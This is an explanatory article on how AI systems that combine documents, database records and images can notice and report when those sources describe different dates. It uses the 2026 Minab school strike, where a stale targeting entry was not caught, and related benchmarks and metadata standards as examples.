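# Teaching AI models to notice and report when their sources differ in age

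## What does it mean for combined sources to differ in age?

AI systems often use evidence fusion to answer a question, which means drawing one conclusion from several sources, such as a document, a database record and an image. The sources rarely describe the world on the same day, and a system that merges them as though they did can describe something that never existed. For example, it might describe a warehouse with a playground when the playground was built years after the warehouse closed.

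Systems that combine text sources often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, and without retrieval it answers from what it learned in training. In a RAG system, a search component first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes of this kind, as Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) noted in *DRAGged into Conflicts*.

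The fetched documents can be of any age. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a question about vitamin D, which may bring back a 2010 guideline of 400 international units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. A conventional system puts both into the model's input, and the reader may get an inconsistent answer that doesn't mention the conflict.

### One building and its dates

Suppose a city planner is choosing a route for heavy lorries and asks an AI assistant in December 2026 what occupies a certain building. The assistant finds a 2016 entry in a business register that lists the building as a warehouse, a 2024 photograph that shows a playground beside it, and an undated web page that describes it as a nursery.

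A storage firm rented the building from 2012 to 2019, and a nursery opened there in 2021, but nobody updated the register. The assistant cannot see this history.

The evaluation date is the date the question is about. It is usually today, which here is December 2026. But if the planner asks who occupied the building during a fire in 2017, the evaluation date is 2017, and the ten-year-old register entry becomes the best of the three sources.

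Valid time is the period during which a statement is true of the world. Record time is the date on which someone wrote the statement down or stored it. The distinction comes from database design, and Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues (1998) standardized its vocabulary in *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts*. They call record time "transaction time" and define it as the period during which the database holds the fact as current. They note that users usually have to supply valid times, whereas the database generates transaction times automatically. This partly explains why the register has a 2016 stamp showing when somebody made the entry but doesn't include 2012 or 2019, the years that matter to the planner.

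Some databases keep both times. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes such a memory for AI assistants. When a fact changes, the system closes the old version and opens a new one, without physically deleting anything. This makes it possible to answer questions that involve both times. *Transaction time models in multi-state life insurance* (2022) gives the example of asking which employer a database, as it stood in 2015, showed for a person in 2010. Similarly, one could ask which occupant the register, as it stood in 2020, showed for the warehouse in 2020. The answer is the storage firm, which had left the year before.

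Images need a capture date, the date the picture was taken, which can differ from the dates it was processed and published. Satellite-image catalogues are built around this idea. In the Open Geospatial Consortium's catalogue standard, a record typically stands for a single scene at one place and time, and Planet (2023), a satellite-imaging company, keeps an image's original publication date in a separate field. If the city uploads the playground photograph to its website in 2026, the photograph still shows the playground as it was in 2024.

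| Source | Date on the source | Period the statement is true of |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry: warehouse | Record time 2016 | 2012 to 2019 |
| Photograph: playground beside the building | Capture date 2024 | At least the day of the photograph |
| Web page: nursery | None | 2021 onwards |

The age gap between two combined sources is the difference between the dates they describe. The gap between the register and the photograph is eight years. The assistant cannot work out a gap for the web page, which could even be older than the register. Perhaps a nursery closed and a storage firm moved in.

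Dates can also mislead when sources copy each other. Suppose a commercial directory copied the register in 2025. Its record time is 2025, but it describes conditions in 2016. A system that reads only the record time would treat the directory as the newest source and as independent confirmation of the register. The system could detect the copying only from provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from, when, and what people or programs did to it.

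### The model's memory is a source too

The model in a RAG system draws on what it learned in training as well as on the documents it retrieves. That training has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which the training data holds little or nothing. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* uses a related term, "reliable knowledge cutoff", for the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For its newer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists June 2026. When the planner asks about the building in December 2026, even that model's knowledge is about half a year behind.

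A single cutoff date simplifies how a model's training data is spread over time. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated cutoffs separately for different parts of models' training data and found that they often differ drastically from the date the developer reports, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for dates at which the answers abruptly got worse. It found two such drops for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had given a cutoff of January 2025. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop was close to the declared cutoff, but the model's recall was already weaker for events in the preceding two years.

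Unlike a register entry, a fact that a model remembers from training has no date attached. For example, Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model answered from outdated US standards with higher thresholds and expressed no doubt that they were current. European Union rules had set the limit at 15 in February 2024, a few months after the model's likely training cutoff, which the benchmark gives as October 2023. In the planner's case, a model trained on the old register would use the warehouse entry, without its date, in every answer about the building.

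### Old, stale, contradictory, or right about different dates

People often run four different situations together here, and they call for different answers.

An old source is one written or captured long before the evaluation date. Age alone does not make it wrong. For example, an April 1912 newspaper report that the *Titanic* had sailed from Southampton is still true.

A source is stale if it is no longer true at the evaluation date, even if it was written recently. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, a four-decade rule under which judges deferred to federal agencies. A legal guide from 2023 was stale on this point within about a year, while one from 1990 had been right for more than thirty. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) use this case in *Stale-Document Poisoning* and define a source's validity boundary as the date on which it stops applying. Whether a document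 is stale therefore depends on the question as much as on the document. In their experiment, they showed models the same text with two different evaluation dates, one before the boundary and one after it.

A source is superseded when a later source has taken its place, as a new law replaces an old one. The 2016 register entry is stale but not superseded, since nobody filed a new one. If the storage firm had stayed and renewed its entry in 2018, the 2016 version would have been superseded but still true.

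Two sources contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same date. Cattan and colleagues found two web pages that give different release dates for a television season, 4 April and 30 May 2017. The second date is wrong because it is the day the season ended, but knowing when each page went online does not show which date is correct.

Two sources can also appear to disagree when each is right about a different date. A search for how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage returned pages giving 35, 37 and 38, and Cattan and colleagues attribute the spread to when the pages appeared. The building could likewise have been a warehouse in 2016 and a nursery in 2026. Even without dates, the photograph does not contradict the register. The playground beside the building makes a nursery more likely, but it could belong to a public park.

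How an answer should handle differing sources depends on why they differ. In the scheme of Cattan and colleagues, an answer should present both sides of a contested question, disregard a false source, combine answers that are all correct, and prefer the most recent information where some sources are outdated. Mentioning the outdated sources is optional. That seems too lenient for the planner, because someone holding a printout of the register needs to know why the assistant's answer differs from it.

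Telling the causes apart is hard, even with text alone. Cattan and colleagues had experts label 458 search queries by why their results disagreed, if they did. Of these, 62 involved outdated information and five involved false information, though these shares reflect how the researchers picked the queries. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reran the test on newer systems. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled 70.0% of the 406 queries held back for testing. Eleven "decision models", fast classifiers that return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text, got between 50.0% and 67.0%. The systems differed most in recognising outdated information. On a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no wrong labels, the classifiers scored between 27.5 and 72.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66.1.

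### Five steps, and how each can fail

For the planner's question, a good assistant would do the following.

1. Find the dates. It notes 2016 for the register and 2024 for the photograph, and it notes that the web page has none.
2. Compare the dates with each other and with the evaluation date. The register is eight years older than the photograph and ten years behind the question.
3. Judge whether the gap matters. Tenants change, so ten years is a long time for this fact.
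4. Adjust the conclusion and its confidence. A nursery is now the likelier answer, but not a certain one.
5. Tell the user. "Probably a nursery. The only listing as a warehouse dates from 2016."

The first step fails when a date is missing or when a system accepts the wrong one, such as the day it downloaded a page. Missing dates are common. For example, the search results that Cattan and colleagues collected include a publication date only where one was available.

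To judge how old a source is, a model needs to know today's date, but it has no clock. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated what year models take it to be, both by asking them and by finding the year at which their grammar switches from past to present or future tense. For models trained to follow instructions, both estimates fell within a year of the end of the training data. If nobody supplies the date, a model used two or three years after its cutoff is therefore likely to assume an earlier year. An assistant that takes the year to be 2024 would regard the playground photograph as new.

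The third step is to judge mutability, which is how readily a kind of fact changes. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MuLan* by contrasting facts that change over time with facts that do not. The footballer Gianluigi Buffon played for Paris Saint-Germain in 2018 but not in 2023, whereas his birthplace does not change. The same ten-year-old register entry can hold both kinds of fact. Its age matters a great deal for the tenant and hardly at all for the street. Misjudging mutability, or never considering it, can lead to deaths. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may have resulted from outdated targeting data, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

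Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a piece of evidence as superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway. A system's confidence matters as well as its answer. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. How far the planner's assistant should lower its confidence in "warehouse" depends on how often buildings of this sort change owners.

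A flag is an explicit statement to the user that the sources differ in age and that this affects the answer. The Llama answer about lead lacked one. An assistant can also raise a false alarm, which is a flag where the age gap makes no difference, such as a warning that the register is ten years old when the planner asks only for the building's street. A planner who gets false alarms with every answer will probably stop reading any warnings, including the one about the nursery.

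A correct final answer does not prove that a system went through any of this. An assistant that repeats the top search result would also say "nursery" if the undated web page ranked first. If the planner had asked in 2016, and that page had been left over from a nursery that closed before the storage firm moved in, the assistant would have given the same answer just as confidently, and it would have been wrong.

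## What has happened when nobody noticed the gap?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. Staff were phoning parents to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that officers had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data.

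The death toll differs by source. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks conflicts, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. It identified the 157, of whom 123 were children. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and in March Iranian officials reported at least 175.

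### What the sources showed, and when

Several kinds of evidence about the building, from different years, existed before the strike. Only some reached the people choosing targets.

- The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, passed on a code that labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, relied on it. The label had once been right.
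- Satellite images show the building leaving the base. The New York Times found that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, that the watchtowers disappeared and that three public entrances opened. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, who was summarising an investigation that Bloomberg had just published.
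- In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. The remarks never reached the people who planned the strike.
- The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings.
- The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that updated them, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. It is unclear whether the Minab school was on it.

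It is also unclear exactly when the school opened. But the fence, entrances and play areas indicate that the label was out of date by about 2017, so it had been wrong for roughly nine years or more when the missiles landed.

Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The planners' pictures were seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing The New York Times. That would date them to about 2019, a year after the commercial image with the football pitch. If both reports are right, the planners' pictures were recent enough to show a school, unless they were too coarse to show the markings. The label described the site as it was before about 2017, and the pictures showed it around 2019. Anyone who compared the two and their dates would have had a reason to ask which was still accurate.

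The 2019 note is a different kind of failure, because an analyst had relevant information but it did not lead to a correction. Accounts differ on what the analyst found. Torpey and The Decoder describe an analyst who spotted changes at the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, wrote that at least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

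Even a model that compared dates perfectly would have missed the analyst's remarks, because it would never have received them. It could still have warned that its newest picture was seven years old.

That warning would have deserved attention because outdated entries were common. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and federal auditors at the US Government Accountability Office pointed to long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. A planner who knew this had reason to doubt any old, unchecked entry even before looking at pictures of Minab.

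### Who should have caught the stale entry

The military had procedures for old data. When a Defense Intelligence Agency entry is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers would also have looked over the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have requested a computer comparison of satellite images to look for changes at the site. It is unclear whether anyone requested one.

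The comparison that detects change starts only after a person notices something odd, and someone who sees one image beside an outdated label has little reason to suspect a problem. An optional step, target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command began the vetting.

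In March, officials told The New York Times that the error probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed. Albergotti also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what a system would have done if asked to look. Central Command did have an AI system in the process, and the school still ended up on the target list.

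That system was the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program that the Pentagon used to identify top-priority targets. It combines satellite imagery, radar, human intelligence and other data, and cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Staff entered the Minab site, still catalogued as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

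In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to Torpey's summary, those officials described over-reliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven.

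If both sides described the position accurately, some users relied on the software to do the check while the supplier relied on the users, so nobody took responsibility for it. Palantir's reply may well be correct contractually, but it does not settle how such a program should work. A program that recommends a target from an old record passes on any error in the record, and the recommendation can look better supported than the record itself.

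After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features have already caught some anomalies, which suggests that at least part of what the users expected was feasible. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and outsiders can't tell how well the features work without figures for missed cases and false alarms.

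Over-reliance on Maven and bad record-keeping may both be part of the explanation. The label was wrong for years before the war began, so software did not create the error, but trust in the software may explain why fewer people looked for errors in the final days.

Staff cuts and the pace of the strikes probably made this worse. The Defense Department's teams for limiting civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% over recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own group had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm each one. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

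The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, since the analyst's note had gone astray by 2019. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

Someone may have noticed that the data was old. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, better detection of old data would not have been enough to prevent the strike.

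Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission also judged that the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. The US State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

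The Pentagon's own findings could settle some of these disputes, but no release had been reported by early December 2026. Investigators sent the findings to Central Command in April, a US official told CNN. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what the public knows so far about the causes comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have an interest in who gets blamed.

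### What is not known about the language model

Maven can use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder wrote that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither shows what happened with this site.

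Other accounts are also cautious about AI's role. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an international law analysis, notes that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in selecting the target. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists Maven and Claude only as "alleged" implicated systems.

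None of these accounts establishes whether a language model read the Minab entry, whether the entry had a date, or whether Maven showed that date to its users. The case is therefore weak evidence about how language models treat dates, though it is good evidence that merging sources of different ages can kill people and that staff may wrongly assume a program checks for outdated information.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

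A similar error led US aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, killing three Chinese citizens. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the failure to a congressional committee that July. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the maps that officers used did not show the new site, and military and intelligence databases still listed the old address. Planners checked proposed targets against those databases to avoid protected buildings, so the check did not catch the error. "Database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort," Tenet said, adding that it had suffered as the work force was "spread thin". The New York Times cited that testimony in its report on Minab, and noted that in 1999 military planners had assumed that the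 CIA had verified the site.

In both cases, a record was not updated after a building's use changed, and people later in the chain trusted that somebody earlier had checked. In Belgrade, the databases all had the same wrong address, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Only the age of the entries, or an outside source such as a recent diplomatic directory, could have prompted doubt. In Minab, newer evidence already contradicted the record, so better software could have flagged the conflict by comparing the two.

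### Out-of-date news from AI assistants

Most errors of this kind are far less serious, and they happen every day. The broadest measurement in news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

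At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, which included both outdated information and invented details, affected 20%. The share with serious errors from outdated information is therefore at most about 20%, and could be much lower.

One of the errors was on a simple question, when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. That answer had been correct for twelve years, and many web pages from those years still give it. The journalists judged only the finished answers, so they could not tell whether the name came from the model's training or from an old page it had retrieved. Better search would help if the model had retrieved an old page, but a model relying on its memory has to recognise that an office-holder may have changed since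 its knowledge cutoff, and look the name up.

The answers date from mid-2025, and all four products have changed since, so the percentages may not match current error rates. The study also covered only news, where the newest source is usually the best and a reader can often check an answer within seconds, advantages that a planner working through a thousand targets in a day did not have.

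## Where do a source's dates come from, and how are they lost?

ChatGPT's wrong answer about the pope may have come from a web page that was correct when it was written. A system can catch that kind of mistake only if it can find the page's date, and dates are less reliable than they look. Documents, databases and images each have several dates, few of which show how long the content stays true.

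### Documents

A web page's code often includes publication and modification dates that programs can read. The page's server may add a "last modified" date. All of these dates depend on whoever runs the site. A publisher who moves an archive to new software can give a ten-year-old article today's date. Many pages, like the planner's nursery page, have no date at all.

Even a correct publication date doesn't show when the facts in a document were true. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives two examples: a 2023 document may discuss events from 2020, and a 2018 document may state a fact that remains true until 2022. Dates in the text, such as "as of March 2016", are usually better evidence, but they need interpretation. Readers can't interpret "last year" or "the current tenant" unless they know when the author was writing, and 03/04/2016 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain.

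Laws have more dates than most documents. EU legislators signed the General Data Protection Regulation on 27 April 2016, the Official Journal published it on 4 May, it entered into force on 24 May, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Someone searching for the newest data-protection rules in 2017 would have found a regulation that companies did not yet have to follow.

The same regulation repeals the 1995 directive that came before it, so it also records which document replaced which. But such records usually appear only in the newer document, so a copy of the 1995 directive saved in 2010 doesn't show that it was later repealed. Internet technical standards, known as RFCs, have the same problem because their text never changes after publication. The 1999 specification of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, still reads as current, and only the index of the series shows that newer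 documents replaced it in 2014. A system that retrieves an old guideline or law therefore has to look elsewhere for its successor.

*TimelyRAG* (2026), a retrieval method for documents that exist in several versions, stores the date each version became available separately from the period its clauses refer to. It records both the start and end of that period when the source gives them, and it gives the period priority over the availability date. A version can support an answer only if it was already available.

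### Databases

Database designers solved a similar problem earlier. The 2011 edition of SQL, the standard language for databases, added support for both valid time and record time, after the standards committees abandoned an earlier attempt in 2001. According to Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019), a designer declares valid time as a "period" made from two date columns. SAP's *Working with Temporal Tables* explains that an application can correct a wrong valid time, but nobody may alter record times afterwards. Tables with both are called bitemporal, and products such as MariaDB support them (MariaDB, *Temporal Tables Part 5*).

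Suppose the city had kept its business register this way. The storage firm filed its entry in 2016. In 2022 a clerk learned that the firm had left and a nursery had moved in, and entered 2022 as the nursery's opening year. In 2024 someone corrected the opening year to 2021.

| Row | Occupant | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage firm | 2012 | No end known | 2016 | 2022 |
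| 2 | Storage firm | 2012 | 2019 | 2022 | Still held |
| 3 | Nursery | 2022 | No end known | 2022 | 2024 |
| 4 | Nursery | 2021 | No end known | 2024 | Still held |

The planner's question, in SQL, asks what is true now:

`SELECT occupant FROM register WHERE valid_at CONTAINS DATE '2026-12-05'`

The query names no record time, so the database uses the rows it holds today, 2 and 4. Only row 4 covers December 2026, and the answer is the nursery. An auditor who wants to know why the city approved a lorry route at the end of 2021 would ask what the register showed then:

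`SELECT occupant FROM register FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2021-12-31 00:00:00' WHERE valid_at CONTAINS DATE '2021-12-31'`

At that time the database held only row 1, so the query returns the storage firm. That is wrong about the building, but it is the information the planner had. Without the system-time clause, the same query would return the nursery, because the city has since corrected its record.

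The weak point is the "no end known" entry. SQL:2011 requires a value in both columns of a period, so designers usually enter a far-off date such as 31 December 9999. A program that reads this date literally would treat the storage firm's tenancy as permanent. Row 1 also doesn't show whether somebody confirmed the tenancy last month or nobody has checked it since 2016. In the planner's actual case nobody updated the register, so even a bitemporal table would contain only row 1. The Minab target entry had the same problem. A second time column would not have corrected the label, although a "last confirmed" date might have prompted somebody to check it.

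### Photographs, satellite images and maps

Most digital photographs carry dates inside the file, in a format called Exif. In the Exif 2.2 specification from JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, the DateTime field gives the date the file was changed, not the date the picture was taken. The capture date belongs in DateTimeOriginal, and DateTimeDigitized records when the picture became digital. These last two match for an ordinary digital photograph, but for a 1966 print scanned in 2010 they differ by 44 years. The newer Exif 3.0 keeps the distinction. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, it says software should update DateTime with every edit but may change DateTimeOriginal only to correct it, fill it in, or, in special cases, delete it.

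Dates in satellite-image catalogues can mislead in similar ways. STAC, a common specification for these catalogues, requires a field called `datetime`. For a single image, this is probably the capture time. For several images combined into one, it is a "nominal" time, and the specification advises providers to choose whichever date is most useful for searching. Providers can leave the field empty only if they give a start and an end date instead. The `created` field is a worse guide to age. According to PySTAC, a software library for the format, it gives the time the metadata was created when it appears on a catalogue entry, and the time the data was created when it appears on a file.

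Many satellite pictures have no single capture date because they are composites. For example, *Estimating high-resolution albedo for urban applications* (2025), a study of how much sunlight city surfaces reflect, took all the images from the Sentinel-2 satellites within a 100-day window, masked out clouds and snow, and kept the median value at each point. If a crew demolished a warehouse during that window, and the satellites got four clear views before the demolition and six after, the median would fall among the later views and the composite would show an empty lot. If clouds had hidden three of those later views, the composite would show a warehouse, with the same date range.

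According to Google's *How images are collected*, Google Earth gives each mosaic a start date and an end date, and turns a vague date such as "Summer 1995" into the range 1 June to 30 September 1995. The "Imagery Date" on screen is the oldest date in the range, so that it is never later than the real capture date. This rule works well for someone checking whether a picture might be out of date, but it can mislead someone checking whether a building existed at a certain time. A picture known only to be from 1943 is dated 1 January 1943, although it may show a shed built that autumn. Google Earth shows no date at the seams between images or for its 3D views, and Google acknowledges that human error can lose or corrupt dates.

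Basemaps, the background imagery in mapping software, have a publication date as well as the dates their images were captured. The mapping software company Esri labels each archived version of its World Imagery map with its publication date, which does not show how old any particular image is. Since late 2018, users have been able to click on a place to see when its image was captured. In Esri's *The World Imagery Wayback in the Wayback app shows conflicting imagery* (2018), a bug report about a building under construction in Plymouth, Massachusetts, the company explained that a newer release may contain older images if they are better in other respects. It marked the bug as one it would not fix.

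Some map services cannot provide the date an image was captured. In *Satellite Image Dates*, a CalTopo support thread, a user of the company's maps found a Google image with a 2022 copyright label, but Google Earth dated what looked like the same image to June 2018. CalTopo replied that its own layer was stitched together from many sources and that it could not give a date for a specific location. An assistant that relied on the copyright label would have dated the image about four years too late.

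### Dating an image from what it shows

When an image's metadata is missing, the image itself may offer clues to its date. *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (2021) lists cues that earlier methods used, including clothing, architecture, the position of the sun and traces left by the photographic process. Those methods work only when the image contains the cues they rely on. The 2021 method instead checks a claimed time against the scene's overall appearance and location, which suits cases where an assistant has a date that may be wrong.

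General-purpose models can now estimate a photograph's year directly. *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested 15 models on 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years. Gemini 3 Pro had the best year score, 0.876, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.734 and the best open model 0.588. An exact year scores 1, and the score falls linearly to 0 at a maximum error that Li and colleagues do not state. If that limit were 20 years, Gemini's score would correspond to an average error of at least two and a half years on single-year answers. The photographs came from a website about a photo-dating game, which probably favours pictures with good clues. A plain aerial view of a roof would be harder, and the planner needs to distinguish years as close as 2019 and 2024.

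Models may also date a source on poor evidence. *Seeing Time* (2026) tested six vision-language models, which take both images and text, and found that they relied too much on image colour instead of real signs of the period. They could therefore mistake a recent photograph with a faded filter for an old one.

Objects in a picture provide a firmer limit, because a photograph cannot be older than the newest thing in it. If the playground has a climbing frame that went on sale in 2020, the picture dates from 2020 or later. For *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) assembled more than 10,000 images of cars, telephones, aircraft and other objects, and labelled each with the year the object first appeared.

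For most pictures, then, an honest date estimate is a range. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates such ranges for artworks. Its model predicts a central date with an interval around it, then adjusts the interval using its errors on works of known date, so that the interval contains the true date with about the stated probability. No comparable method appears to exist for undated photographs of buildings.

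### What provenance standards record

Two standards are designed to keep a source's history attached to it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards, published one of them, PROV, in 2013. It is a vocabulary for describing histories in terms of entities (such as a document), activities (such as a scan or an import) and agents (the people or programs responsible). It can record when an activity produced an entity, which entity came from which, and whether one is a revision of another. A commercial directory that copied the city register could use PROV to link each copied row to the 2016 original.

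Anybody can write a PROV statement, and PROV has no built-in way to tell a false one from a true one. Its dates are also for when a record was made, so for the register entry it would give 2016 but not the years of the tenancy.

The second standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), adds signatures. Its "Content Credentials" record where and when a file originated, what edits followed and which other files went into it. The camera or editing program signs this record and ties it to the file with a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, so software can detect tampering. For a composite image, the list of files that went into it could preserve the date of each one.

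A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not that the content is true or the history complete. An old photograph can get its first credential today. C2PA also considers it potentially acceptable for a publisher to replace a photograph's record with one that keeps only the publishing information. The photograph would then pass every check but have no capture date.

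The standard's trusted time-stamp proves that a file existed at a certain moment, so it sets a latest possible date, and the file may be much older. If the climbing frame in the photograph was first sold in 2020 and the time-stamp is from 2024, the photograph was taken between those years, even if it has no Exif date.

C2PA's guidance describes how somebody might abuse this. A man takes another person's years-old video of civil unrest, strips its credential, attaches a new one and presents the video as recent. The new credential is valid. A news producer exposes the trick by searching an archive for the video's fingerprint and finding the earlier credential. That works only if somebody stored the original credential in an archive the producer can search.

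### One register entry on its way to the assistant

The 2016 register entry can lose its date at several points before it reaches the planner's assistant.

The first is copying between databases, as when the commercial directory imports the register in 2025. The year 2016 survives only if the import puts it in a separate column.

Suppose the directory does keep the date. It publishes a guide to the district with "register data from 2016" on the first page, and in 2026 a property website reposts the guide on a page with a 2026 publication date. The guide's photographs may lose their dates too. The Library of Congress (2013) reported on a survey in which several popular services stripped embedded information from uploaded images, and noted that this almost always removes the date taken along with the copyright notice. In a 2019 test by IPTC, Facebook kept a few rights-related Exif fields and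 removed the rest. Both findings are old, but according to C2PA's guidance such losses are still common on social media.

Next, the assistant's search system splits the guide into passages short enough to retrieve. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) used passages of 512 characters, roughly 80 words. The warehouse listing is on page 14 and the date is on page 1, so a search for the building returns the listing without the date. *MTRACE* (2025), a system for collections that span long periods, adds the article's title and identifier to the front of each passage, which helps if either contains a date.

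The system then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings are poor at separating versions of the same text. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally close to both versions, so the search cannot identify which one is in force. The search needs the date as a separate field stored with the embedding.

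Some systems also have a model condense the material before storing it. One study measured how this affects dates, using ten long conversations that a model wrote and people checked. Each conversation spanned several dated sessions, and 321 of the questions about them concerned time. The table shows the share of these 321 questions that each system answered correctly.

| What the system kept | Correct answers to questions about time |
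|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 62.3% |
| Original passages marked with session dates | 50.2% |
| Facts that a model extracted, with date fields and quotes | 31.2% |
| Original passages in a standard RAG system, without date markers | 14.0% |
| GraphRAG, which summarises groups of related facts | 7.5% |
| A summary that the system updated as the conversation went on | 0.9% |

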